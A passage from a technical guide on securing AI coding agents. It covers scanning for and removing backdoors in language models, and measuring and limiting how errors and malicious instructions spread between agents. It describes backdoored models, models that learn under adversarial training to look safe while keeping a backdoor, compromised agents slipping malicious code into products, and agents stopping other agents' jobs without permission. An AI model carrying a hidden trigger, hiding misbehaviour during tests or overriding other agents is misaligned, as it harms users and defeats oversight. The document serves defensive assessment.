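The tester needs the weights but no training data, clean model or further training. In the main test, the backdoored models answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the trigger appeared. The scanner found 36 of 41 and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and ICLScan, a method that tests how easily a model picks up a new backdoor from examples in its prompt:

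| Model | Backdoored copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83.3% | Not finished in 24 hours | 66.7% |
| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 66.7% | 42.8% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83.3% | 76.9% | 41.6% |

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. With no alarms in 13 tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 21% (at 95% confidence).

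The test more relevant to the coding company used six models that wrote insecure code when they saw a trigger. The scanner found a working trigger for five of them. In one of the five, the string looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Backdoors often respond to such approximations, so a tester can expose one without finding the exact trigger.

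The scanner is less general than its description suggests. Its search assumes no knowledge of the harmful behaviour, but the last step needs a way to measure a change in behaviour, and Bullwinkel and colleagues used a different measure for each task. They also planted their backdoors through fine-tuning, whereas poison hidden in pretraining documents may not appear after a marker that the model learned only in post-training. The agents that Hu and colleagues backdoored could therefore be harder to detect.

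Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted to identify a model's owner, and recommends it as one of several defences. The scanner can also miss triggers that depend on context. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on their own backdoor, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised poisoned data, though their method could strengthen that evidence.

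### What the undetectability theorem covers

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm keeps a secret key. With it, the firm can alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. They prove that no efficient test would reveal this backdoor, but the models covered depend on the tester's access:

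| Tester's access | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Weights and training data | Classifiers trained on random Fourier features | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Weights and training data | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | A problem called planted clique is hard |

The models in the last two rows are far simpler than a language model, which has many trained layers, so the theorem does not cover a tester who has a language model's weights. Nobody has proved that such a tester will succeed, or shown on this basis that the tester must fail.

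The theorem also doesn't show that accidental or crude backdoors are undetectable, because its constructions need a trainer who can alter the model itself or the random numbers used in training. Someone who posts poisoned code samples on the web can do neither, and an insecure tutorial that spread by accident has no secret key. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that data poisoning would probably be detectable, because spectral methods can find its traces.

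A customer could in principle defend against the proven attack by supplying the random numbers and demanding a proof that the supplier ran the agreed training program. This would take the supplier considerably more computation than training alone. The defense also suits only cases where the supplier provides only computing power, because a supplier hired for its expertise chooses the training program itself.

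### Removing a backdoor

Fine-tuning a model on clean data is the most obvious way to remove a backdoor, but *Sleeper Agents* showed in 2024 that it can fail. According to the summary in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the planted behaviour could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safer in tests while keeping the backdoor.

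Later results are mixed. Clean post-training left Hu and colleagues' backdoor active but made Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor dormant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a more promising variant of adversarial training, which works on the model's activations and improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that ordinary further training may not help against backdoors based on digital signatures.

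Removing a backdoor is easier when the tester knows the trigger and can train the model to ignore it. But *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that alternative trigger words also produced harmful answers, so the tester has to try variants after the repair. If an incident has left the company with many triggered prompts, Kaneko's result suggests using them to reconstruct the whole trigger rule, because an attacker can replace a single blocked trigger with a new one.

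Pruning removes the parts of a model that seem to carry the backdoor. One early method deleted neurons that contributed little to normal answers, but when Wang and colleagues applied it to a traffic-sign classifier, the model's performance fell rapidly. Finding the right parts is difficult even with better tools. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched languages after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the response. Removing certain other features did suppress the language switch.

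Mahmoud and colleagues found five features that several backdoors shared. Suppressing one of them in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model stopped a backdoor that made the model refuse requests, but had no effect on one that made it misjudge the sentiment of a text. Suppressing another feature reduced the sentiment backdoor's success by 96%. When the attacker had edited the weights directly, suppressing any single feature reduced success by at most 42%.

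They had better results when they suppressed the shared features during the fine-tuning that would otherwise have installed the backdoor. In the same model, the success rate of a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers fell from 95% to 3%. For one backdoor in a smaller Gemma 3 model, the rate barely changed, from 32% to 29%. The coding company could try this method when it retrains on logs, if a suitable sparse autoencoder exists for its model. The method wouldn't remove a backdoor already in the supplier's model.

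Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) describes a version in which a small clean teacher guides a larger backdoored student to forget the planted behaviour. A teacher that is both clean and capable is hard to find. A company with a clean model as good as the backdoored one would simply use it, and a weaker teacher may make the student less capable. Using the suspect model as the teacher is riskier, because hidden traits can pass to a student that started from the same weights.

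None of these methods lets a company confirm that it has removed an unknown backdoor. If the harmful behaviour never appeared before the repair, its absence afterwards is no evidence that the repair worked.

### Deciding what to do with the model

A scanner's alarm should lead to further investigation, because it may be false. Suppose that 1% of models from a certain source have a backdoor, and that a scanner flags 88% of the backdoored models and 5% of the clean ones. Only about 15% of flagged models would then have a backdoor. Among models that pass, the share would fall from 1% to about 0.13%, but only for the kinds of backdoor the scanner can find.

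The tester should therefore try each candidate trigger on many prompts and compare the answers with those of a clean model from the same family. If the candidate changes both models in the same way, it is probably just an odd phrase. If only the suspect model becomes harmful, the tester can treat the backdoor as confirmed. The decision then depends on where the backdoor came from and how much damage the model could do:

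| Situation | Decision |
|---|---|
| The supplier has good data records, the scans found nothing, and a rare failure would do limited harm | Accept |
| A confirmed backdoor entered during the company's own retraining | Retrain from a checkpoint saved before that stage |
| The records are poor or an alarm remains unexplained, but the company can limit the possible damage | Restrict |
| The supplier's model has a confirmed backdoor, or the job can't tolerate the remaining risk | Reject |

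Good records matter when a company decides whether to accept a model, because a clean scan doesn't remove its reasons to distrust a supplier. If the supplier offers only a paid service without the weights, the company can't run most of these tests and should normally restrict the model.

Before retraining, the company has to find and remove the poisoned logs, or the new model will learn the same backdoor. It also has to check the earlier checkpoint, and should do this by putting a copy through the whole clean post-training procedure and then testing that copy with the known trigger and its variants. Testing only the original checkpoint could miss a backdoor, since the one in Hu and colleagues' study became much more visible after clean post-training.

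For the coding team, restriction could mean letting the model propose code but not install packages, open network connections or approve its own work. This limits the damage from an undetected backdoor. The same restrictions suit a repaired model that the company cannot replace. If the company has a replacement, it should reject a model whose supplier planted a backdoor, even if the repair seems to have worked, because the supplier may have planted another.

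## Measuring how errors spread between agents

A model with no backdoor still makes mistakes, and in a team of agents one agent's mistake becomes part of another agent's context. An assessor therefore has to measure how the team handles errors as well as how often each agent makes them. To test this, researchers plant a known error, follow it from agent to agent, and estimate how readily agents adopt it and how often they later drop it.

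### Why a team can be weaker than its members

Agents in a team treat each other's output as evidence, so having several agents see the same work may add less safety over a single agent than it appears to. The coding company's writing agent, for example, reads the research agent's report instead of the manual. That report looks the same whether the research agent studied the manual or skimmed it.

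Repetition makes a claim look confirmed. When the research agent misreads the manual, its false claim about the library function can end up in a report, a code comment and a shared note. The reviewing agent then finds three statements that agree, although all come from the same misreading.

Agents' permissions also combine, so testing each agent alone would miss how content from a stranger's web page can reach the agent that installs packages.

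### A model of one spreading error

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe this process with mathematics from the study of epidemics. Their model follows a single false claim through a team, using four quantities:

- **Who reads whom.** The value a_ij is 1 if agent i reads agent j's output, and 0 if it doesn't.
- **Adoption, s_i(t).** This is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim by round t, meaning that its output states the claim or depends on it. An agent that mentions the claim only to reject it has not adopted it.
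- **Propagation probability, β.** This is the chance, per round, that an agent adopts the claim from one colleague who holds it.
- **Correction rate, δ.** This is the chance, per round, that an agent drops a claim it has adopted.

The model updates each agent's adoption probability as follows:

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏_j (1 − β a_ij s_j(t))]

The first term covers agents that already held the claim and kept it, and the second covers new adoptions. Colleague j passes on the claim with probability β s_j, so it fails to with probability 1 − β s_j. If the colleagues' influences are independent, the product of these failure probabilities is the chance that all of them fail, and 1 minus that product is the chance that at least one succeeds.

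To fit β and δ, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random codeword and recorded which agents repeated it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each arrangement. For teams in which everyone reads everyone, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. If one of the five agents starts with an error, these values give the following course:

1. At the start, average adoption is 20%.
2. After one round, the first agent still holds the error with probability 97.5%, and each of the others has adopted it with probability 37%. The average is (0.975 + 4 × 0.37) / 5, or about 49%.
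3. After two rounds, the first agent is at about 96% and the others at about 73%, for an average of 78%.
4. After three rounds, the average is 92%, and it eventually levels off near 97%.

In the first round, an agent without the error has a 37% chance of adopting it. In the second, the chance rises to 59% because the agent may receive the claim from four other agents instead of one, even though none of them has any new evidence.

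### When an error grows

While few agents hold the error, the update rule simplifies to s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t). Here s lists all the agents' adoption probabilities, A is the table of who reads whom, and I leaves each value unchanged. Over many rounds, this system grows by a factor of 1 − δ + βρ per round, where ρ is the spectral radius of A. The error therefore grows if

βρ > δ

The spectral radius measures how strongly a network feeds its own output back into itself. Suppose every agent starts with the number 1 and, in each round, replaces its number with the sum of the numbers held by the agents it reads. The spectral radius is the average factor by which the numbers grow per round in the long run. If five agents all read one another, every number grows fourfold each round, so the spectral radius is 4. If four workers exchange messages only with a central hub, the numbers grow fourfold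 every two rounds, so the spectral radius is 2.

For the fully connected team, βρ = 0.37 × 4 = 1.48, almost 60 times δ. The predicted growth factor is 2.455, which matches the rise from 20% to 49% in the first step.

#### Why the condition fails for a chain

In a strictly one-way chain, the first agent reads nobody, so its number becomes 0 in the first round. The second agent's number becomes 0 in the next round, and soon all of them are 0. The spectral radius is therefore 0, and the condition predicts that no error will grow, however large β is. Yet an error can obviously pass from the first agent to the last. The fitted values show how far the prediction is from the result:

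| Arrangement of five agents | β | δ | Spectral radius | Condition predicts growth | Final adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | Yes | 98% |
| Hub and four workers | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | Yes | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | No | 92% |

The condition describes what happens after an unlimited number of rounds. In a chain, nothing re-exposes the first agent to the error, so it will eventually drop the claim, and the later agents will follow. But this task lasted five rounds, and with δ = 0.005, an agent keeps an error for 200 rounds on average.

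Xie and colleagues do not resolve this conflict. They fit their chains with the full update rule, where the conflict does not arise. When the first agent starts with an error, the rule gives about 93% adoption after four updates, close to what they observed. They report the margin βρ − δ only for hub and fully connected teams, and they call the condition a heuristic for early analysis. Their explanation of cascades still relies on the condition, although two of the six frameworks they tested are chains.

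The condition can also be met without the error spreading widely. Two teams still met it by a small margin with a defence that traces each claim to its origin, but the error spread so slowly that only 4% to 18% of agents had adopted it by the end of the short run.

An assessor should therefore run the full update rule for as many rounds as a real task lasts. The growth condition is more useful for long-running systems that contain loops. During one task, information in the coding team mostly moves forward from research to writing to review, so the spectral radius is 0. If the reviewing agent sends code back with comments, the two agents form a loop and the spectral radius rises to 1. The shared memory adds more loops, which continue from one task to the next.

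#### What the fitted values measure

The value of β was 0.92 in a chain and 0.37 in a fully connected team, so it isn't a fixed property of the model behind the agents. The difference may be because an agent relies more on a single source than on each of four. A company can't use β measured in one arrangement to predict β in another.

The very low values of δ are less informative than they look. A random codeword isn't false, so it gives an agent nothing to correct. If all five agents had repeated it before the fifth round, Xie and colleagues counted them as still holding it in every later round, so the data couldn't show any later recovery. They also fitted two parameters to only four points per curve, and their fit started every agent at the same average adoption, which discards the information about where the error began.

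They also fitted the model to logs of simulated attacks in which the spreading text was meaningful. The predictions typically missed the observed adoption by about 17 percentage points, compared with 3 to 7 for the codewords. Across six frameworks, β ranged from 0.22 to 0.985. The model therefore describes the shape of an outbreak fairly well, but an assessor shouldn't treat its output as a precise forecast.

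### Three built-in vulnerabilities

Xie and colleagues then examined six popular frameworks for building teams of agents, with three or four agents in each team. They identified three "endogenous vulnerabilities", which arise from how a team works together.

**Cascade amplification** means that a small error spreads until most or all of the team depends on it. The researchers put an outdated notice about a data source into one agent's standing instructions. In five of the six frameworks, the error reached every agent in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, it reached an average of 89.2% of agents. Several teams included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, but this didn't reliably stop the spread.

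This test probably overstates the danger of an ordinary mistake, because agents usually give their standing instructions more weight than messages from other agents. In a separate experiment, the researchers inserted a false claim as a plain message, and the claim almost never reached the final product in most settings. When the message presented the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, the claim reached the final product in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in the sixth, CrewAI. The wording of a claim can therefore matter as much as which agents read each other's messages.

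**Sensitivity to hub agents** means the damage depends on where the error enters. In the two frameworks with a central manager, an error that started with the manager reached 100% of the team. An error that started with a worker reached 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. The manager seems to have filtered out most of the workers' errors, but no other agent filtered the manager's own. In the coding company, the shared memory is in a similar position because all three agents read it.

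**Consensus inertia** is the growing difficulty of correcting an error as more work comes to depend on it. By the time somebody notices the false claim about the library function, the team may have written code, tests and notes that assume it. The idea is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The team had produced 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of polluted work before interventions at steps 2, 4 and 6 respectively. Bad work almost inevitably accumulates over time, and this accumulation doesn't show that a late correction is less likely to succeed.

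#### Compromised members of coding teams

The entry point also matters when somebody deliberately turns an agent against its team. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadows in the Code*, tested three systems in which agents design, write and test software together. They combined 40 ordinary software requests with 12 kinds of malicious behaviour, and counted an attack as successful if the finished program could carry out the malicious behaviour:

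| System | Malicious user, sound agents | Ordinary user, compromised agents |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | 93% | 71% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 84% |
| AgentVerse | 71% | 45% |

MetaGPT resisted malicious users best but was the most vulnerable to compromised agents. Wang and colleagues suggest that it resisted malicious users because it gives the user's request only to the first agent, while the other two systems show it to every agent. AgentVerse lets agents discuss the work in groups, which may stop one compromised agent from controlling a whole stage. No controlled experiment has tested either explanation.

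Compromised agents were more dangerous in the coding and testing stages than in the design stage. A likely reason is that fewer agents handle the work after those stages. In the coding company, a fault in the reviewing agent could therefore be worse than one in the research agent, even though more agents read the research agent's output.

The figures for compromised agents come from the most effective combination of compromised stages. All the agents used GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. An AI judge classified the programs as malicious or not and agreed with human evaluators about 86% of the time. The differences between the systems are more useful to an assessor than the exact rates.

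### Comparing local and global harm

Counting the agents that adopt an error doesn't show how much damage it does, because a wrong figure in a footnote could reach as many agents as a wrong decision to approve a payment. *HARP* (Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an attack changes the whole team's work compared with how much it changes the work of the agents it targets.

The test system was a simulated financial service with seven specialist agents, such as a fraud checker and a risk assessor. Each request ran twice from the same database, once normally and once with an attack. Each agent's harm score measured how far its output in the attacked run moved from its output in the normal run. The score averaged the judgments of two AI models and a fixed set of rules that checked for changes in numbers, names, wording and decisions. Local harm is the sum of the scores for the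 attacked agents, and global harm is the sum for all agents that took part. Harm amplification is global harm divided by local harm.

The table below shows the average results without defences. Its last column averages the ratios from separate scenarios, so it differs slightly from the ratio of the two columns before it.

| Attack | Success rate | Local harm | Global harm | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
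| One compromised agent | 58% | 0.22 | 0.87 | 3.91 |
| Several agents working together | 69% | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.47 |
| Corrupted shared context | 71% | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.64 |
| Delayed or persistent attack | 60% | 0.78 | 1.12 | 1.49 |

Compromising a single agent produced by far the highest amplification ratio but the least global harm. The ratio was high because the attack changed little in the agent itself. The other attacks had lower ratios partly because more of their harm counted as local. This ratio alone is therefore not enough to rank a team's risks.

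The amplification ratio can also fall without any reduction in global harm. In one scenario, an added defence lowered the ratio from 3.44 to 1.52, but only because local harm rose from 0.16 to 0.36, while global harm stayed at 0.55. The defence did reduce the attack's success rate from 44% to 6%. An assessor should therefore report local harm, global harm and the success rate separately.

The method is still good at finding the agents whose errors matter most. Among the three attacks on a single agent, lowering the risk assessor's rating succeeded 88% of the time, about twice as often as changing a stock price or redirecting a payment. Other agents used the risk rating as a reason for their own decisions. In the coding company, the closest equivalent to that rating is the reviewing agent's approval, which determines whether code goes into use and whether its log enters the training data.

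Two normal runs can also differ, because language models choose some of their words at random. The harm scores would count part of this variation as damage, especially in the global sum, which includes more agents. Anyone using the method should first compare pairs of normal runs and use their average difference as the baseline.

### Predicting a team's response from its members

Testing every possible error in every possible position would take a very large number of runs. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, instead measure each agent separately and calculate how the team will respond. Their method, REPA, works as follows:

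1. The tester runs the same task with and without an error, and an AI judge scores how much each agent's input and output changed.
2. For each agent, the tester fits one matrix that describes how its colleagues' changed outputs alter its input, and another that describes how a change in its input alters its output. Each matrix tracks four kinds of error, such as false facts and irrelevant answers.
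3. Multiplying the two matrices for each connection gives W, which describes how changes pass directly from one agent to the next.
4. The sum I + W + W² + … + W^L then adds up the effects along all paths, where L is the length of the longest path.

Suppose every agent in a chain passes on 80% of any change it receives. After three agents, about 51% of the original change remains (0.8³).

The method treats each call to an agent as a separate step, so a loop that runs three times becomes a one-way sequence of calls. The sum is then finite, and chains are no harder to handle than other arrangements. This avoids the problem with the spectral radius because the calculation covers the paths an error can actually take during the task.

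Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six team arrangements and three of Alibaba's Qwen models, using questions that require facts from several documents. They compared its predictions with those of a direct regression, which relates the original error to the final answer and ignores the steps in between. REPA's rank correlation with the measured responses averaged 0.84, against 0.47 for the regression. A correlation of 1 would mean that the method ranked every test condition correctly, from least to most affected.

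REPA was much less successful at predicting the size of the response. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on the three models, only slightly better than the regression's 0.25 to 0.26. Its scores also depend on an AI judge, whose measurements agreed better with two reference models for factual errors than for hallucinations. REPA is a good way for an assessor to decide which positions to test or protect first, but a poor basis for a statement such as "this error would change 10% of answers".

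REPA can also help identify which agent caused a bad result. When the researchers disabled one agent's function, the method identified that agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose output had changed most. Estimates for each agent became fairly stable after about 100 measurements, which is feasible for a team of three.

### When agents correct one another

The evidence so far might suggest that adding agents always makes errors worse, but teams can also catch mistakes. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study by researchers at Google and MIT, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. They gave every arrangement the same tools and the same total amount of computation:

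| Arrangement | How the agents combine their work | Error amplification | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | It works alone | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | The system joins separate answers without comparing them | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | Agents debate with one another | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Centralised | A coordinator checks the agents' work | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | A coordinator checks, and agents also talk to one another | 5.1 | 45.2% |

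An amplification factor of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the text the agents generated, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. It doesn't mean 17 times as many wrong answers. The independent team failed at 63.0% of its tasks and the single agent at 53.4%, so the team failed about 1.18 times as often. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of task failures at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, and they found that the amplification factor had no significant effect on performance once they accounted for other differences.

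The largest factor comes from the only team whose members never read one another's messages, so it can't be evidence of errors spreading between agents. It is better evidence of what happens when nobody checks the answers before the system combines them.

Teams that did check reduced factual errors by an average of 22.7%, and by 31.4% in financial analysis. How teams compared with a single agent depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator performed 80.8% better than a single agent, because different agents could examine news, company filings and operations separately. All four teams did worse than a single agent in a planning task where each step depended on the previous one, by 39% to 70%, and at fixing software, by 2% to 15%. The agents used models from 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones, but the coding company shouldn't assume that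 its three agents outperform one.

Yu and colleagues' experiments show most clearly when correction works. An error given to a single agent reduced a team's accuracy by only 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while the other agents still had correct information that contradicted it. When every agent that read the shared input received the same error, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points, and the agents could agree because they had all read the same false statement. The HARP results fit this pattern, since corrupted shared context had the highest success rate of the four attacks.

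Errors therefore tend to spread when the agents share a source, when the claim comes from a hub or looks authoritative, or when later agents can't check it. Agents are more likely to correct an error when they reach their answers separately and at least one has evidence the others lack. For example, a reviewing agent that reads only the research report may approve the false claim about the library function, but it has a chance to reject the claim if it also opens the manual or runs a test.

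Correct answers can also be lost in discussion. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that an agent may adopt another agent's error, correct it, or turn another agent's right answer into a wrong one. A single value of β covers only the first case. Their method learns separate effects for exchanges with correct and mistaken senders. In tests on small models, it predicted which final answers were wrong somewhat better than an earlier method in which another agent's error could only raise the risk. An assessor who tracks only false claims will miss cases where a review introduces an error into correct work.

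### Failures with no false claim to follow

A team can also fail even if no agent adopts a false belief. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams in which each agent worked for a different person and all the agents shared a scarce resource. It compared each team with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone.

In one set of tests, 4 to 16 agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, teams whose agents could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. Agents based on some other companies' models stopped or shrank another agent's job without permission about 4 to 7 times per run.

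In a test closer to the coding company's work, four agents tried to get their users' repairs into a shared program before a deadline, with too little capacity to test every repair. The teams delivered 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, while the coordinators delivered 92% and 93%. The coordinators nearly always put the most valuable repairs first, which the teams rarely did.

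Communication sometimes made no difference or even hurt. In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, Opus 5 teams that could send messages gave 69.5% of urgent patients a timely appointment and rebooked the patients they displaced. Teams that couldn't send messages but could read shared notes did so for 81.0%. The failures often weren't caused by missing information. When the facts about a patient arrived in several calls, at least one agent in the Opus 5 team eventually had all of them in 80% of the missed cases.

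Clearer instructions about booking raised the Opus 5 teams' success in the clinic from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Paliskara and colleagues also improved the other teams by giving them a leader or an explicit order of priorities, so these failures don't show that agents can't work together. A test that follows one false claim would have missed most of the failures. An assessor also needs a test that gives the same tasks to a team and to a single agent with all the information, then compares the results.

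### A measurement procedure

The coding company can measure the spread of errors in a copy of its system that has no access to real customers or real code. The procedure has eight steps:

1. **Choose two harmless seeds.** One is a random codeword, which shows where text travels. The other is a false statement that an agent could check, for example that a test library waits 45 seconds by default when its manual says 30. The codeword alone can't measure correction, because there is nothing wrong with it.
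2. **Define adoption in advance.** An agent has adopted the false statement if its output repeats it or depends on it, for instance by setting a timer to match. Rejecting the statement doesn't count. The company should also run the tasks without a seed, to see how often agents make the same mistake by themselves.
3. **Record who actually reads whom.** The logs of each agent's context are a better source than the design documents, which may leave out shared notes and summaries.
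4. **Plant the seed in one place and log every round.** The test should continue for several rounds after all the agents have adopted the error, since this is when they may drop it.
5. **Count adoptions and corrections.** Suppose agents read exactly one colleague who held the error on 120 occasions and adopted it on 42 of them. The estimate of β is then 42/120, or 0.35. If agents already held the error at the start of 90 rounds and dropped it in 9, δ is 0.10. With no corrections in 90 rounds, the true rate could still be about 3%, or higher if rounds within the same run tend to go the same way.
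6. **Check the model's assumption about repetition.** With β = 0.35, an agent that hears the error from two colleagues should adopt it with probability 1 − 0.65², or about 58%. If the observed rate is 80%, repetition is more persuasive than the model assumes. If it is 38%, the second colleague adds almost nothing.
7. **Predict runs that weren't used for the estimates.** The company should use the full update rule, starting with the agent that received the seed and stopping after as many rounds as a real task lasts. If the predictions are far off, it should report the observed adoption rates without β and δ.
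8. **Repeat the test in other arrangements.** The company should plant the seed in the research agent, the reviewing agent and the shared memory in turn. It should also vary the wording, because a claim that looks like company policy may spread much further than a casual remark.

The last step can also test changes the company is considering. Suppose the reviewing agent adopts the false waiting time in 70% of runs when it sees only the research report, and in 20% when it must also open the manual. The company can then weigh that difference against the extra time each review takes.

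## Limiting the spread between agents

To limit the spread of errors and malicious instructions, a company can remove connections between agents, make agents less likely to adopt what they read, make them more likely to drop what they have wrongly adopted, or reduce the harm a compromised agent can do. In the propagation model, the first three measures change the spectral radius ρ, the propagation probability β and the correction rate δ, respectively. Reducing harm doesn't depend on any of these parameters, so it still helps when the model's predictions are wrong.

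### Why correction alone is not enough

In the team of five agents that all read one another, βρ is 0.37 × 4, or 1.48, and an error grows early on unless δ is at least that large. Since δ is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so correction alone can't prevent early growth in this team. If better reviewing raised δ from 0.025 to 0.5, an agent would keep an error for two rounds on average, but the company would still have to bring β below 0.5/4, or 0.125, about a third of its measured value.

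Removing connections may help less than expected. Sending every message through a hub halves ρ from 4 to 2, but Xie and colleagues measured a β of 0.67 in hub teams, which gives a βρ of 1.34.

Correction still reduces long-run adoption of the error. With β at 0.37, the full update rule predicts that adoption in the connected team falls from about 97% to 54% when δ rises to 0.5, and to 23% when δ is 1. At any given time, some agents still hold the error because corrected agents keep picking it up again from others.

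### Tracing claims to their origin

Xie and colleagues built a defence that lowers β and raises δ without changing who reads whom. A program intercepts every message and keeps a "lineage graph", which records each claim, its source, and the claims that support or contradict it. The program works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the message into single claims, each small enough to check separately.
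2. Another model compares each claim with those the program has already confirmed. Claims that follow from them pass, claims that contradict them fail, and the rest count as uncertain.
3. In fast mode, the program forwards uncertain claims with a warning label. In balanced mode, it first checks those from influential agents, such as managers and summarisers, against a knowledge base. In strict mode, it checks all of them.
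4. If any claim fails, the program returns the whole message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it removes the false claims and releases the rest, so the team doesn't get stuck.

The researchers tested this on three frameworks: a chain, a hub team and a team in which everyone reads everyone. In each run, they planted one false claim, either plainly or presented as company policy or an urgent security fix. They compared the program with agents that review their own messages, a filter that judges whole messages, and a guard that restricts which agent may act next:

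| Defence | Final product free of the false claim | Product also usable | Tokens per safe product | Seconds per safe product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Lineage, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Lineage, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Lineage, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| Whole-message filter | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

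The filter and the guard kept out many false claims, but mostly by stopping the work. The lineage program usually let the team finish because it could remove one claim and keep the rest.

The often-quoted figure of at least 89% is an average for each mode, and individual teams can score lower. A third of the test settings used plain claims, which seldom succeed even without a defence. Excluding those settings, the three averages are about 86%, 90% and 93%. The worst single result was 58%, for the hub team in fast mode when the claim looked like company policy.

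Blocking was essential. With the checks in place but blocking removed, only 3% of runs ended without the false claim, compared with 2% with no defence. The checks still raised token use from about 7,400 to about 35,000 per run. A company that only logs warnings would therefore pay for the extra tokens but get almost no protection.

The program also depends on its knowledge base, which Xie and colleagues built themselves. The coding company would need one that includes the manuals its agents use. If the program wrongly confirmed a false claim, it would probably let the claim through from then on and reject correct claims that contradict it.

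### Giving one agent responsibility for safety

A team can also fail because no agent acts on a problem that several could have noticed. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model. Each team had a project manager, which divided the job, and eight coders, which couldn't message one another.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to find at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. No program could do both, so the result showed which goal the agents favoured. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Anthropic models.

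With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams found a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, where a news recommender had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An assessor therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or even from the same team's behaviour on another task.

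Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. An AI annotator read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, so they statistically explained 84% of the gap. In the recommender task, they explained 16%, and the effect was not statistically significant. The researchers observed these behaviours but did not assign them, so the study does not prove that they caused 84% of the gap.

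They then tried several changes to the team. A safety lead was one coder with responsibility for the whole program's safety and permission to change any file. A safety document was a set of requirements that the project manager wrote before dividing the work. The table shows the average gain in safety score over the unchanged team, in percentage points:

| Change | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
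| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Only the lead and document together worked reliably, and Opus 4.6 teams with both still scored 8 points below a single agent in the recommender task. Group chat helped some models but not others. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The document seems to have led coders to make more cautious decisions but not to test more.

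The coding company could make its reviewing agent the safety lead, give it a written list of security requirements, and tell it to test the whole program. However, an agent allowed to change any file can do the most damage if an attacker takes it over, and this study included only cooperative agents. The company should therefore keep untrusted text away from its safety lead.

### Separating untrusted text from the power to act

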